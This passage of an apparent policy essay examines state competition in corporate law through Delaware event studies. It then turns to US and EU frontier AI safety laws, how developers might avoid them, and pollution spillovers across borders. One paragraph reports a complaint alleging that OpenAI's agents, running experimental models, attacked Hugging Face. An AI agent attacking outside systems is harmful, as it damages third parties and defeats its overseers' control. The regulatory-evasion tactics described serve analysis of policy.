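Defenders and critics also count the studies differently. Bebchuk and colleagues say that six of the eight found gains and two found losses. Romano counts all eight as positive, though in one of them the significant gain appeared only in a subset of the companies. Both sides put the average for all eight at 1.28 percent. The critics call this modest, about what a company gains by adopting confidential shareholder voting. Romano replies that announcements of new investments, joint ventures, products and acquisitions usually move a share price by less than 1 percent. Her argument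 is stronger here, since 1 percent of a $10 billion company is $100 million.

The cause of the gain is harder to identify. Companies seldom change their legal home for its own sake. Of the 150 moves in Romano's 1985 study, 63 accompanied a programme of mergers and acquisitions, which investors tend to welcome. Managers are also more likely to ask shareholders for approval to move when the company is doing well.

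A company's share price can rise when it moves to a state whose law is bad for shareholders. Suppose managers propose moving to a state that makes takeovers harder, and the new law lowers the company's value by 1 percent. Investors may infer that the managers expect a hostile bid. If that raises the estimated chance of a bid by 5 percentage points, and a bid would lift the price by 30 percent, the inference adds 1.5 percent to the price. The share price rises by a net 0.5 percent, and an event study would record the move as a gain.

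In her defence, Romano says her 1985 study sorted the moves by the business plan behind them and found no significant difference in returns between the groups. Bebchuk and colleagues object that she sorted them partly by information investors did not have at the time, such as acquisitions made the following year. They also quote her warning that the rough grouping might have hidden a difference. The 1998 study, by Randall Heron and Wilbur Lewellen, left out moves that coincided with other big news, such as a dividend increase, and found no average gain. Shares fell when companies moved to strengthen their takeover defences and rose when they moved to limit directors' liability. Romano answers that the fall was significant only on the day of the shareholders' meeting, when investors already knew about the proposal.

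### One wrong date

An event study also goes wrong if researchers pick the wrong day, as happened with Sonoma Pharmaceuticals, a company worth about $6 million. The SMU Corporate Governance Initiative's *Cross-firm empirical evidence* (2026) tracks companies that have proposed moving their charters, mostly to Texas or Nevada, since June 2024. It first dated Sonoma's proposal to April 24, 2026, when the shares fell 37 percent. But that day Sonoma had announced a sale of $4 million of new shares at about a quarter below the previous closing price. Sonoma filed its proposal to change states on April 27, when the shares fell 2.6 percent.

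The tracker's sample has 47 companies, so this one mistake shifted the average by about 0.7 percentage points. It also made Sonoma the only company with a statistically significant reaction. After this and other corrections, the average reaction to announcing a move was −0.22 percent, and no company's reaction was statistically significant.

A fall of 37 percent is large enough to prompt a second check, but smaller errors are easier to miss. United States Antimony's stock appeared to gain 6.5 percent on the day of its announcement, but the date was wrong, and on the correct date the stock lost 2.1 percent. The company's previous legal home also turned out to be Montana, not Delaware. The tracker's staff still had to check about 30 of their 49 dates against company filings, so the corrected average is provisional.

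Researchers usually expect changes in company governance to be worth 0.2 to 0.5 percent, and 47 companies would be too few to detect an effect that small, even with perfect dates. The smallest average effect that a study like this can reliably detect is roughly 2.8 times the spread of the individual returns, divided by the square root of the number of companies. With a spread of 2.86 percent and 47 companies, that is a little over 1 percentage point. Detecting an effect of 0.5 percent would take about 260 moves, and detecting 0.2 percent would take about 1,600. The 607 changes of legal home that Kahan cites for 1995 to 2013 would be enough to detect an effect of about 0.3 percent.

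### What a premium for Delaware would prove

Bebchuk and colleagues argue that even if all these problems were solved and researchers agreed that a Delaware charter adds 2 percent to a company's value, this would not show that competition serves shareholders. Competition could push every state toward laws that favour managers, and Delaware could still come out slightly ahead because of its court and its long record of decided cases. The premium is only a comparison between Delaware and other states, so it can't show whether competition has made state laws as a whole better or worse for shareholders.

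Critics of state competition point to the British City Code on takeovers, which forbids managers to block a genuine bid unless shareholders agree. No US state offers companies such a rule, and neither does the District of Columbia, so comparing Delaware with Ohio can't show what shareholders lose without it. That would require comparing American company law with the law the country would have had without competition, which nobody can observe. Romano replies that the critics compare real states with an ideal national law rather than with one that Congress would actually pass.

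Romano also argues that studies may find no premium because, in a market that works, each company has already chosen the state that suits it. A large company that expects complicated mergers might gain 2 percent in value from Delaware's court, so it incorporates there. A small company with no such plans might lose 1 percent to higher fees, so it stays in its home state. Each is worth as much as its choice of state allows, so a researcher who compares them may find no difference even though the law matters to both. On this view, competition could be working well even though Daines's premium disappeared.

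This reply is sound, but it makes her position hard to test with Tobin's Q. A premium for Delaware companies would support the case for competition, but only a clear loss in value would count against it, and the studies that report losses have the same selection problem as those that report gains. Event studies are more informative, because a company that moves had not yet settled in the state that suited it best. But they show only what the companies that moved gained, and those that stayed may have had good reason to.

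### Laws that lowered share prices

Takeover laws offer a more direct test, because legislatures passed them at known times and few people on either side of the debate think they helped shareholders. If competition rewards good laws, a state that passes a harmful one should lose companies.

The best-known event study, by Jonathan Karpoff and Paul Malatesta, covers 40 such laws in 26 states. On the day a newspaper first reported a proposed law, shares in the companies it would affect fell by an average of about 0.3 percent, or 0.4 percent in Romano's account. They did not fall significantly on days when legislators acted on the bills. Researchers who looked at Delaware's milder law separately found either no significant effect or a small gain.

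Three states went further than the rest in protecting companies from hostile takeovers. Pennsylvania and Ohio passed laws that could force a hostile bidder to give up its short-term profits. Massachusetts required companies to have staggered boards, in which only some directors face election each year, so a hostile buyer needs more than one election to win control. Event studies found that all three laws lowered share values substantially.

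Bebchuk and colleagues checked whether these states had lost charters as a result. Using 6,530 public companies at the end of 1999, they calculated the share of companies headquartered in each state that were also chartered there. The average state kept 38 percent. Ohio kept 55 percent, Pennsylvania 40 percent and Massachusetts 30 percent. California, which had no takeover laws, kept 22 percent. Excluding Delaware, Pennsylvania ranked seventh in attracting companies from other states.

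They found a similar pattern for ordinary takeover laws after controlling for other features of companies and states. They estimated that a state with none of the five standard types would raise the share of local companies it keeps from 23 to 50 percent by passing all five. On these figures, states gain in the competition for companies by passing laws that shareholders dislike.

The raw numbers don't all fit this pattern. Illinois had four of the five standard laws but kept only 11 percent of its companies. Local influence might also explain the pattern. In a state where big companies have influence over the legislature, managers may get the takeover law they ask for and also prefer to keep their charter there, whether or not the law passes.

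Ofer Eldar and Lorenzo Magnolfi press this objection in *Regulatory Competition and the Market for Corporate Law* (2020). When they repeated the analysis with a fixed effect for each state, which compares each state with itself over time, the result reversed, and takeover laws were associated with keeping fewer companies. But states passed the great majority of these laws between 1985 and 1991, and the data begin in the mid-1990s, so this result rests on relatively few changes in the law.

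They model each company's choice among all the states, using more than 80,000 yearly observations of about 8,700 companies. Most companies stay where they are, which could mean that they like their state's law or that nobody has thought about it. They therefore assume that a company reconsiders its legal home only in some years, and estimate how often from the data. After allowing for this inertia, they find that companies of average size and ownership clearly dislike anti-takeover laws, and that large companies with many institutional investors dislike them most. They estimate that Delaware would lose about 11 percent of its market share, and $35 million to $70 million a year in franchise taxes, if it adopted stronger protection against takeovers.

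A separate study by Subramanian of where companies incorporate found that the three states with extreme laws kept fewer of their companies. Bebchuk and Cohen reproduced his result, but it disappeared when they treated the Massachusetts law separately from the other two and controlled for other features of the states. With only three such states, it is difficult to separate the effect of their laws from the effect of their other features.

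Shareholders did limit the damage in Pennsylvania. Romano reports that institutional investors pressed companies to opt out of the state's 1990 law, as it allowed. Most of the state's public companies did so, and hardly any other state copied the law. Bebchuk and colleagues reply that managers of the companies that didn't opt out kept strong protection, and that the state lost nothing.

Eldar and Magnolfi (2025), in *Explaining Delaware's Dominance*, argue that Delaware's success came less from any particular rule than from leaving hard questions to expert judges. Companies kept incorporating there even as its courts changed their approach to the poison pill, a device that makes a hostile takeover prohibitively expensive by letting shareholders other than the bidder buy new shares at a discount. The courts upheld the pill in 1985, struck down particular uses of it in 1988, and became more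 lenient again in 1995.

In one model, a state can fix the balance of power between managers and shareholders by statute or leave it to a court, which gets the balance right with some probability. A court is more useful when the right balance varies from case to case, as during a wave of takeovers, and when the judges are good. Delaware's share of public companies rose from about 35 percent in 1980 to almost 60 percent in 2010. In the model, virtually all of that rise comes from more takeovers and the growth of institutional investors, who want more protection.

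Sanga attributes much the same rise mostly to companies imitating one another after a legal shock in the mid-1980s. On Eldar and Magnolfi's account, Delaware offered something valuable that other states would have trouble copying, whereas on Sanga's it won largely because other companies were already there. A legislator in another state who wanted to learn from Delaware's success would have to know which explanation was correct, but the growth in Delaware's market share fits both.

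### Two studies of Senate Bill 21

In 2025, Delaware passed a law that made deals with controlling shareholders easier to shield from lawsuits. *The Price of Delaware Corporate Law Reform* (Khoo and Tallarita, 2025) compares the 1,000 largest Delaware companies with the 1,000 largest American companies chartered elsewhere, using February 18, 2025, the first trading day after the bill's announcement, as the event date. After adjusting for size, profitability, debt and other characteristics, it finds that the Delaware companies lost about 1.4 percent in market value relative to the others, or roughly $700 billion.

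In *Did SB21's Changes to Delaware Corporate Law Harm Shareholders?*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Tiago Duarte-Silva and Aaron Dolgoff, economists at the consulting firm Charles River Associates, found no discernible effect. They followed the shares of S&P 500 companies only, from the bill's introduction on February 17 until the governor signed it on March 26. They gave every company equal weight and didn't adjust for differences in size, industry or sensitivity to the market. Delaware companies did better on some of the days the bill advanced and worse on others.

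Much of the disagreement probably comes from these choices. Random movement in share prices is about five times as large over 27 trading days as over a single day, so a loss of 1.4 percent is much harder to see. The longer window also includes the effects of other news, and American share prices fell by about a tenth between February 19 and March 13, 2025, as investors worried about tariffs. The S&P 500 leaves out smaller companies, where a dominant shareholder is more common and the new law matters more.

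Khoo and Tallarita have further evidence that investors were reacting to the law. Companies lost about 0.25 percent more for every additional 10 percentage points of the votes that one shareholder held. Companies whose founders or insiders hold shares with extra votes lost about 2.4 percent more than other Delaware companies. The pattern held when they adjusted for risk in other ways. Actively managed funds also cut their holdings in Delaware companies after the announcement.

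The $700 billion figure is less certain than the 1.4 percent. Together, the two figures imply companies worth $50 trillion in total, so the dollar figure seems to be based on the assumption that the largest companies lost the same percentage as the rest. The S&P 500 study gives some reason to doubt that.

Duarte-Silva and Dolgoff acknowledge limits to their null result. Investors might have expected the bill before its introduction. Or, if companies can leave Delaware cheaply, share prices would hardly depend on its law. But managers or a controlling shareholder must agree to the move, so the option to leave does little to protect the other shareholders in the companies the law affects most.

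### Did competition find good law, and could anyone tell?

No study has shown that competition seriously harmed shareholders on most of company law. For example, the 1986 law let shareholders excuse directors from liability for carelessness. Romano reports that three event studies of the law found no significant effect on share prices, and that five studies of companies adopting the clause found gains, losses or no effect, depending on the method. Takeover laws did cost shareholders money. It is unclear whether states passed them to attract charters or to please local companies, but competition did not remove them, and Pennsylvania's was still in force twelve years after it passed.

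Observers could tell that Pennsylvania's law was bad because it was extreme, it affected a known group of companies, and share prices fell as the news came out. Yet the state kept its companies, so this clear signal was not enough to make legislators change course. Delaware's law is harder to judge. It may well be the best available for many companies, but decades of research have not established even whether a Delaware charter raises a company's value, because the plausible effects are a few percent at most and companies choose their own state.

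An AI safety rule could have as clear a starting date as Pennsylvania's takeover law. But an AI developer's share price would mostly reflect what the rule costs the developer, and no market price would measure how much safer it makes the people it protects.

Officials may prefer another measure even where a price exists. When Delaware's Supreme Court upheld Senate Bill 21 in February 2026, Governor Matt Meyer cited a sharp increase in incorporations during 2025 (Delaware News, 2026). But the law firm Foley & Lardner found that public companies' departures from the state had not slowed materially by the first quarter of 2026. Neither count measures whether shareholders were better off, but a governor whose state depends on the franchise tax still has reason to watch the number of charters.

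## Which frontier AI rules a company can avoid by moving

Tesla changed the law that governs its directors by moving its charter from Delaware to Texas, without moving a factory. A frontier AI developer that moved its charter would keep almost all of its safety duties, because the laws that California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now have on the most capable models do not depend on where a company is incorporated.

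### Charter, staff, computers and customers

A legislature can apply a rule to a company based on where it is incorporated, where it has its headquarters and staff, where it does its computing, or where people use its product. Moving engineers or a data centre costs far more than reincorporating elsewhere, and a company can escape a rule based on where its product is used only by giving up its customers there.

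A company is governed by the company law of the place where it is incorporated, and little of that law concerns safety. OpenAI's operating company, for example, is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. A developer might loosen that duty by reincorporating in another state. But the duty doesn't require a safety plan, a test or an audit, and in Delaware only shareholders can sue to enforce it.

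Some duties probably depend on where a company's staff work. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, added whistleblower protections to the state's Labor Code for employees who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. The law does not specify whether these employees must work in California. American labour law usually applies by place of work, so a developer that moved its safety team to Texas might escape this part of SB 53.

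A company cannot avoid New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act just by training its model in another state. As amended by the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the act applies only to models that are developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. Training a model in Tennessee does not count as developing it in New York, but the act still applies if a customer runs the model in Brooklyn.

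SB 53 has no clause about territory. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a large enough model. A legal analysis on JD Supra, where law firms publish notes for clients, expects California to apply the law to companies that sell AI products in the state, as it does with its other business laws. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a study of ways around the EU's AI Act, quotes a passage in the Act's preamble that extends it to companies outside the EU if they intend people in the EU to use their systems' output. One stated reason is to prevent circumvention.

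Distance still protects some developers in practice. Suppose a large foreign lab publishes its model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and a New York company runs the model on its own machines. The RAISE Act would seem to apply to the lab because the model is operating in New York. But the state's attorney general would have trouble collecting a fine from a lab with no office, staff or bank account in the United States.

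### What the laws require

The three state laws define "catastrophic risk" in nearly the same words, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as damage.

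They also define a frontier model the same way, as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Later fine-tuning counts toward the total, so a developer can't stay under the limit by doing a smaller first run and adding the rest later. The heaviest duties fall on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Affiliates' revenue counts too, so a rich company can't avoid these duties by putting its AI lab in a small subsidiary.

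A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework that describes how the company decides whether a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger, and how it protects the model's weights from theft. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessment. It must also send summaries of any assessments of the risks from using its models internally to the state. It must report serious incidents within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois.

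| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois | EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same | 10²⁵ operations, or named by the EU's AI Office |
| Severe harm | More than 50 dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Same | Same | Wider, including harm to rights and the environment |
| Main documents to publish | Safety framework, report on each new model | Same | Same, plus a redacted audit report | Safety framework, possibly in summary |
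| Outside checks | Optional | Optional | Yearly audit from 2028 | Outside evaluation under the Code, with exceptions |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 | Duties August 2025; fines August 2026 |

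None of the state laws sets a minimum level of safety. Each developer chooses its own danger thresholds and remedies, and the state can fine it for publishing a false account of them or for not following them. A company may therefore find a vague framework easier to comply with than a precise one.

The EU rules go further. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and European rules up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes two levels of duty. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. Providers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect them against cyberattack. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how to do this. Companies that sign it must use outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be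 safe or they can't find qualified experts.

Europe's lower threshold covers many more models. According to CSIS, by May 2026 the research group Epoch AI had identified three models above 10²⁶ operations (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and about fifteen more between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. Developers rarely publish these figures, so the true numbers are probably higher. Europe also counts more kinds of harm. Its Code covers large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, and a single death can count as a serious incident.

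The maximum fines differ even more. A developer with $10 billion in revenue could be fined up to $300 million in the EU and up to $1 million per violation (0.01 percent of its revenue) in California.

### Why the American laws look alike

New York's RAISE Act originally differed from California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the original act defined large developers by the computing they used, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amendment adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum fines by 90%. It also copied much of the rest of California's law, including several sentences in which the California Legislature explains why the law is necessary.

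New York had enacted its amended text by early April 2026, when California's SB 53 had been in force for about three months. California's Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to publish its first yearly summary of incidents until January 2027. Evidence that California's law had reduced danger therefore can't have been the reason New York's legislators copied it. They may have had other good reasons, such as sparing companies two sets of paperwork, but Vanberg and Kerber's warning that selection among rules depends on perceived success applies here.

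Illinois copied most of the same provisions and added an annual audit. From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor to check whether it complies with the law's framework and reporting rules. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The auditor may see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. The audit mainly checks whether a company followed its own framework, so a company with weak safety thresholds could still pass.

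Legislators in other states had considered stronger versions. CSIS recounts that California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have put duties on companies that rent out computing power and required developers to be able to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. New York's first bill required outside evaluation, but legislators removed that requirement after fierce opposition. California added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and dropped it before the final vote. A bill that never becomes law shows only what legislators are willing to pass, so nobody learned whether the shutdown requirement would have made anyone safer, although CSIS describes all this as states serving as laboratories of democracy.

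CSIS doubts that the similarities come from Europe exporting its rules. American states took their computing threshold from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and the same companies, researchers and campaign groups advised legislators in both America and Europe. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported SB 1047 and then led part of the work on the EU's Code. Because the four jurisdictions consulted the same people, their rules are closer to one experiment than to four independent ones.

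DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, calls the state laws very similar in scope and substance except for the Illinois audits, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as a national compliance standard in effect. This similarity saves companies money, but it also removes most of the differences we could compare through competition between states. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) acknowledges a similar trade-off between countries, where coordination makes it harder for companies to move to laxer regimes but also reduces experiments with rules.

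A future federal standard could narrow the differences further, even if Congress did not displace the state laws. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that each of the three laws lets a developer comply by meeting a federal standard that state officials have accepted as equally strict. In California and New York, this option covers only incident reporting, and New York still requires a copy of every report. Illinois would also accept a federal substitute for its framework and audit duties, but only if the federal rule requires independent audits. A developer that chooses the federal standard and then breaks it also violates state law.

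### Comply, evade or leave

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe regulation as a three-step game between governments and companies. A government decides whether to regulate. Companies then comply or try to evade the rule by shifting their business to a place where it doesn't apply. The government can then tolerate the evasion or extend the law to conduct abroad that affects people at home. In their summary for ProMarket, an online magazine on competition and regulation, they add that a company may respond by withdrawing from the market altogether.

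Suppose, using invented numbers, that an audit costs a developer $5 million a year and its customers in Illinois bring in $40 million a year in profit. If Illinois required audits only of companies with headquarters in the state, a developer based there could move its head office for $2 million and save money within a year. Legislators who foresee this will apply the rule to every company with customers in Illinois. The developer will then pay for the audit rather than give up the $40 million in profit.

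Wyoming has about a twentieth of the population of Illinois, so by the same arithmetic its customers might bring in $2 million a year. If Wyoming were the only state to require an audit, the developer would make more money by leaving. A small state therefore can't experiment alone with an expensive rule. But once Illinois requires the audit, Wyoming can demand a copy of the same report without giving the developer a reason to leave.

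States with frontier AI laws wrote them from the start to cover companies wherever they are based. Companies therefore can't avoid these laws by moving, but they can still avoid them in other ways.

- *Stay below a threshold.* A company can train smaller models or distil a large one, which means training a small model on its outputs. New York's earlier text covered some distilled models, and the final version doesn't mention them.
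- *Redefine the product.* *Red Teaming AI Policy* discusses how Workday, a maker of software for hiring, might argue that its system falls outside the EU's rules because a human makes the final decision. Developers of general-purpose models would find this harder, because the rules cover the model itself.
- *Pay the fine.* For the smallest company that SB 53 treats as large, a $1 million fine is at most 0.2 percent of its yearly revenue. In Illinois, a large developer that never files the required disclosure statement owes $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus its unpaid fees. Bad publicity might cost it more, as might the stricter law that could follow.

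Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold also consider companies that share the profits of evasion with a friendly government, which then protects them. Frontier developers can offer a government the construction work and tax revenue that a large data centre brings. But Texas can't offer a developer relief from California's safety rules in exchange for a data centre, because those rules don't depend on where the data centre is. States can compete for it with cheap land, power and tax breaks, but that competition may teach them little about which safety rules work.

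### Where to release, and when

A developer could avoid New York's RAISE Act by withholding its model from the state. A company that trained its model elsewhere, blocked users in New York and kept its own staff there from using it would have a good argument that the act didn't apply. The same approach is less promising under California's SB 53, which defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party and doesn't say where that party must be. If California can apply the law to a developer at all, a release only in Texas would still require a published report on the model.

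A developer that delays a model's release everywhere postpones some duties. The report on a new model is due at release, and the EU's rules apply mainly once a model is on the European market. But all three states also cover models in internal use. A developer that keeps its best model for its own engineers must still follow a safety framework that covers this use, and send the state a summary of any assessment it makes of the risk from it.

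General law also applies to AI models before release. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that OpenAI's agents carried out a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while running on experimental models in a research environment. The complaint's caption cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are far older than SB 53 and cover many kinds of business.

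### One model for fifty states

Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, argues in *A First Principles Resolution to Distribution of AI Policy Authority* that developers have much less freedom to vary their products than this suggests. He contrasts them with pig farmers. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, the U.S. Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs raised in certain conditions. A farmer can build new pens only for the pigs he sells to Californians, but in Frazier's view a developer can't do the same, because a second frontier model would take months and cost about a billion dollars. If California changed how companies train their models, everyone else would get California's model. He would therefore leave the development of frontier models to Congress and the uses of AI to the states.

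His argument is strong for rules about training. If a state required developers to leave certain virology papers out of their training data, a developer with customers there would leave them out of its only training run, and people in the other forty-nine states would also get a model trained without those papers.

SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law, however, require a company to publish documents, report incidents and, in Illinois, hire an auditor. They do not prescribe how to train a model, so a developer can comply with all three using the same model. After training, it can also vary filters, age checks and limits on who may open an account from state to state at modest cost. Frazier's example supports a national rule on training data better than one on reports or audits.

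Frazier's point is also a problem for people who want states to experiment, because a training rule that changes the model everywhere leaves no place without the rule for comparison. Rules that cost little to follow also spread beyond the states that adopt them. A developer that has written a framework for California gains almost nothing by using a worse one elsewhere, and its auditor for Illinois will examine the same laboratory that serves Ohio.

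*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), written while the EU was still drafting the AI Act, explains when a local rule spreads in this way. A company is more likely to follow a rule everywhere if the rule covers more of its business and if keeping two versions of its product would cost more. For example, if a company would save $3 million a year by skipping a safety test outside Europe but spend $10 million a year maintaining a separate European product, it will run the test for everyone. Companies have varied release dates more often than they have made separate models, perhaps because varying dates costs less.

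### Companies that left or threatened to

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, then still a draft. Within days he said that it had no plans to leave. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, warning that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. The bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, answered that it would apply to any company doing business in California, so a company could not avoid it by moving. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the following month. His veto message, which CSIS quotes, objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give people a false sense of security. It is hard to know how much the warnings about departures affected his decision.

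Companies have withdrawn products or held them back, but mostly because of privacy law. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. It restored the service about four weeks later, after adding an age check and new privacy information. In July 2024, Meta said it would not release its next models that handle both images and text in the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. Its main dispute with European regulators at the time was over training models on people's posts.

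Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice in July 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Neither had to leave Europe to do so, because the Code is voluntary. A company that doesn't sign it must still comply with the AI Act by some other means.

Governments can also restrict where a company sells. According to CSIS, Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos model in April 2026 because the model was so good at finding software vulnerabilities. In June the US government used export controls to block access to Mythos and a related model, Fable, for people who were not US citizens. People abroad lost access regardless of what their own countries' safety rules allowed.

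None of these companies moved its headquarters or charter to escape a frontier safety law. They made their threats while legislators were still writing the law, when a company could hope to change the rule without having to act on the threat. Withdrawing a product also gives governments evidence only about the benefits people lose. Italians could see what they lost when ChatGPT was unavailable for a month, but nobody could count the harms that its absence had prevented.

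### What is left to compare

The Illinois audit is the most distinctive American rule, but its effect will be hard to measure. Every large developer with users in Illinois will come under the rule in January 2028, or soon after passing the revenue threshold, so researchers will have few similar unaudited companies for comparison. They could compare each company before and after the rule applies, but the company will be selling different models afterward.

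Companies just below $500 million in revenue would make a better comparison group, since a company that earns $490 million is much like one that earns $510 million. If there were thousands of companies on each side, a jump in safety at the threshold would be good evidence that the audits work. But very few companies train frontier models, and there may be none near the threshold in a given year.

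The state laws leave more room for differences between companies than between states. Each developer writes and publishes its own framework, so the public can compare when each company would stop a release. But developers also differ in their models, customers and engineers. If one had fewer serious incidents, a legislator couldn't easily tell whether its framework was better or its models were less capable.

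## When the harm falls outside the jurisdiction that sets the rule

The laws of California, New York and Illinois apply to developers wherever they have their headquarters, but each state's legislators decide whether to pass such a law, and they answer to their own voters. A weak rule on frontier AI can hurt people in neighbouring states, whereas the services of Tiebout's towns affect only their own residents. A state's willingness to adopt a stronger rule depends on how much of the harm from a weak rule, and how much of the cost of a stronger one, falls on its own residents.

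### What a state saves and what it pays

A state that looks after only its own residents adopts a safety rule when

*its share of the harm × total harm avoided > its share of the cost × total cost*

Suppose a rule costs $200 million a year, all of it borne by one state because the developers, their staff and their owners live there. The rule cuts the yearly chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe by 0.1 percentage point, which is worth $1 billion a year to the country, five times what the rule costs. But the state would suffer only 4 percent of the harm, so the rule is worth $40 million a year to its residents. Its legislators reject it, and the country is $800 million a year worse off. The state would need to bear a fifth of the harm to break even, and even California has only about 12 percent of the American population.

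A state can also adopt a rule that makes the country worse off. Suppose a rule costs the country $200 million a year and prevents $150 million of harm. A state that bears 2 percent of the cost and 4 percent of the harm pays $4 million and saves $6 million, so it adopts the rule, and the country loses $50 million. If the state bore 4 percent of both, it would reject this rule and accept the billion-dollar one, as the country would.

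A state whose law covers every company with customers there can easily bear only a small share of the cost, because shareholders and customers in other states pay much of it. Illinois, where none of the best-known frontier developers has its headquarters, went further than California or New York by requiring yearly audits. California, home of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, considered outside checks and dropped them. The condition predicts this pattern, but three states are too few to show that legislators reasoned this way. Illinois also acted last and could build on two existing laws.

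Critics of state AI laws worry about rules that cost outsiders too much. In Reason's *California's Tech Regulations Could Strangle AI Innovation for the Whole Country*, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute objects that California's rules on automated decisions make companies rebuild their products nationwide. He compares the state to a laboratory with bad ventilation: "Once the fumes escape the hood, it's no longer an experiment". His objection is strong if the rule costs the country more than it saves. But a rule that spreads can also protect people in states that would never have passed it.

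A frontier AI law that cuts the yearly chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe by 0.1 percentage point is worth $1 billion, and one that cuts it by 0.015 points is worth $150 million. Nobody can currently tell these two effects apart, so people who disagree about the danger will also disagree about whether a state has done too little or too much, even when they are judging the same law.

Legislators may care about people outside their jurisdiction, or care more about the next election than about a rule's costs and benefits. Researchers can study pollution to check whether legislators neglect harm to outsiders, because pollution is measurable on both sides of a border.

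### Pollution near the border

If a Brazilian county allows housing without sewers near the point where a river leaves the county, it keeps the housing while the sewage flows into the next county. *Decentralization and Pollution Spillovers* (Lipscomb and Mobarak, 2017) tests whether counties take advantage of this. Brazil's national and state governments set minimum standards, but counties can zone land, fine polluters and set stricter standards. The paper uses 5,989 water measurements from 372 pairs of upstream and downstream monitoring stations.

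Lipscomb and Mobarak followed each station as Brazil redrew its county borders. The country had 3,991 counties in 1980 and 5,507 in 2000. When a county splits, a station that stood in the middle of it may end up just upstream of a border, while the river and the land around it stay the same. Comparing stations near borders with stations far from them would be misleading, because places near borders differ in other ways and officials often put stations where the water already worries them. Crowded counties might be more likely to split, so Lipscomb and Mobarak also compared stations that ended up much closer to a new border with stations that ended up only a little closer.

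Biochemical oxygen demand, the amount of oxygen that microbes use to break down waste in the water, rose by 1.5 to 3 percent for every kilometre nearer the downstream border. Over 10 kilometres, that compounds to an increase of 16 to 34 percent. The rise was steepest just before the river left the county, and every extra border between two stations added 3 percent. The pattern did not appear in the years before a county split, which makes it less likely that growing towns caused both the split and the pollution. Satellite images of night lights also showed more new settlement along rivers in the downstream parts of counties.

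The economist Hilary Sigman found a similar effect in the United States, where the federal government lets states take over enforcement of its water pollution law. According to Lipscomb and Mobarak, her 2005 study found that water quality was 4 percent worse downstream of states that had done so, at a cost of about $17 million a year. Her *International Spillovers and Water Quality in Rivers* suggests that countries may also add substantially to their neighbours' pollution through rivers that cross national borders, but the size of the estimated effect depends on whether she controls for lasting differences between countries.

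Sigman studied two pollutants in rivers around the world, a local one and a regional one that affects other jurisdictions. After she controlled for lasting differences between places, countries that left more decisions to lower levels of government had more of the regional pollutant, but not more of the local one. Lower-level governments apparently did less to control pollution when it affected other jurisdictions.

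Air pollution follows the same pattern. *Gone with the Wind* (Monogan, Konisky and Woods, 2017) compares the locations of major American air polluters with those of other industrial facilities, which might also cluster near borders for reasons such as cheap land or transport. The air polluters were significantly more likely to be near a state's downwind border. In a summary for the journal, Monogan and colleagues add that the effect was stronger for plants with highly toxic emissions and in states that used generous incentives to attract factories, and weaker in states with strong environmental programmes.

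Morehouse and Rubin (2026), in *Downwind and Out*, found that coal plants were disproportionately located where the wind would carry their smoke out of their own county or state. Gas plants, which pollute much less, were not. Coal plants need a lot of cooling water and rivers often form borders, which could explain why the plants are near borders but not why they favor downwind ones. An earlier version of the paper estimated that 50 to 75 percent of emissions leave the state within 12 hours. Some counties that broke national air standards received substantial pollution from coal plants in counties that met them.

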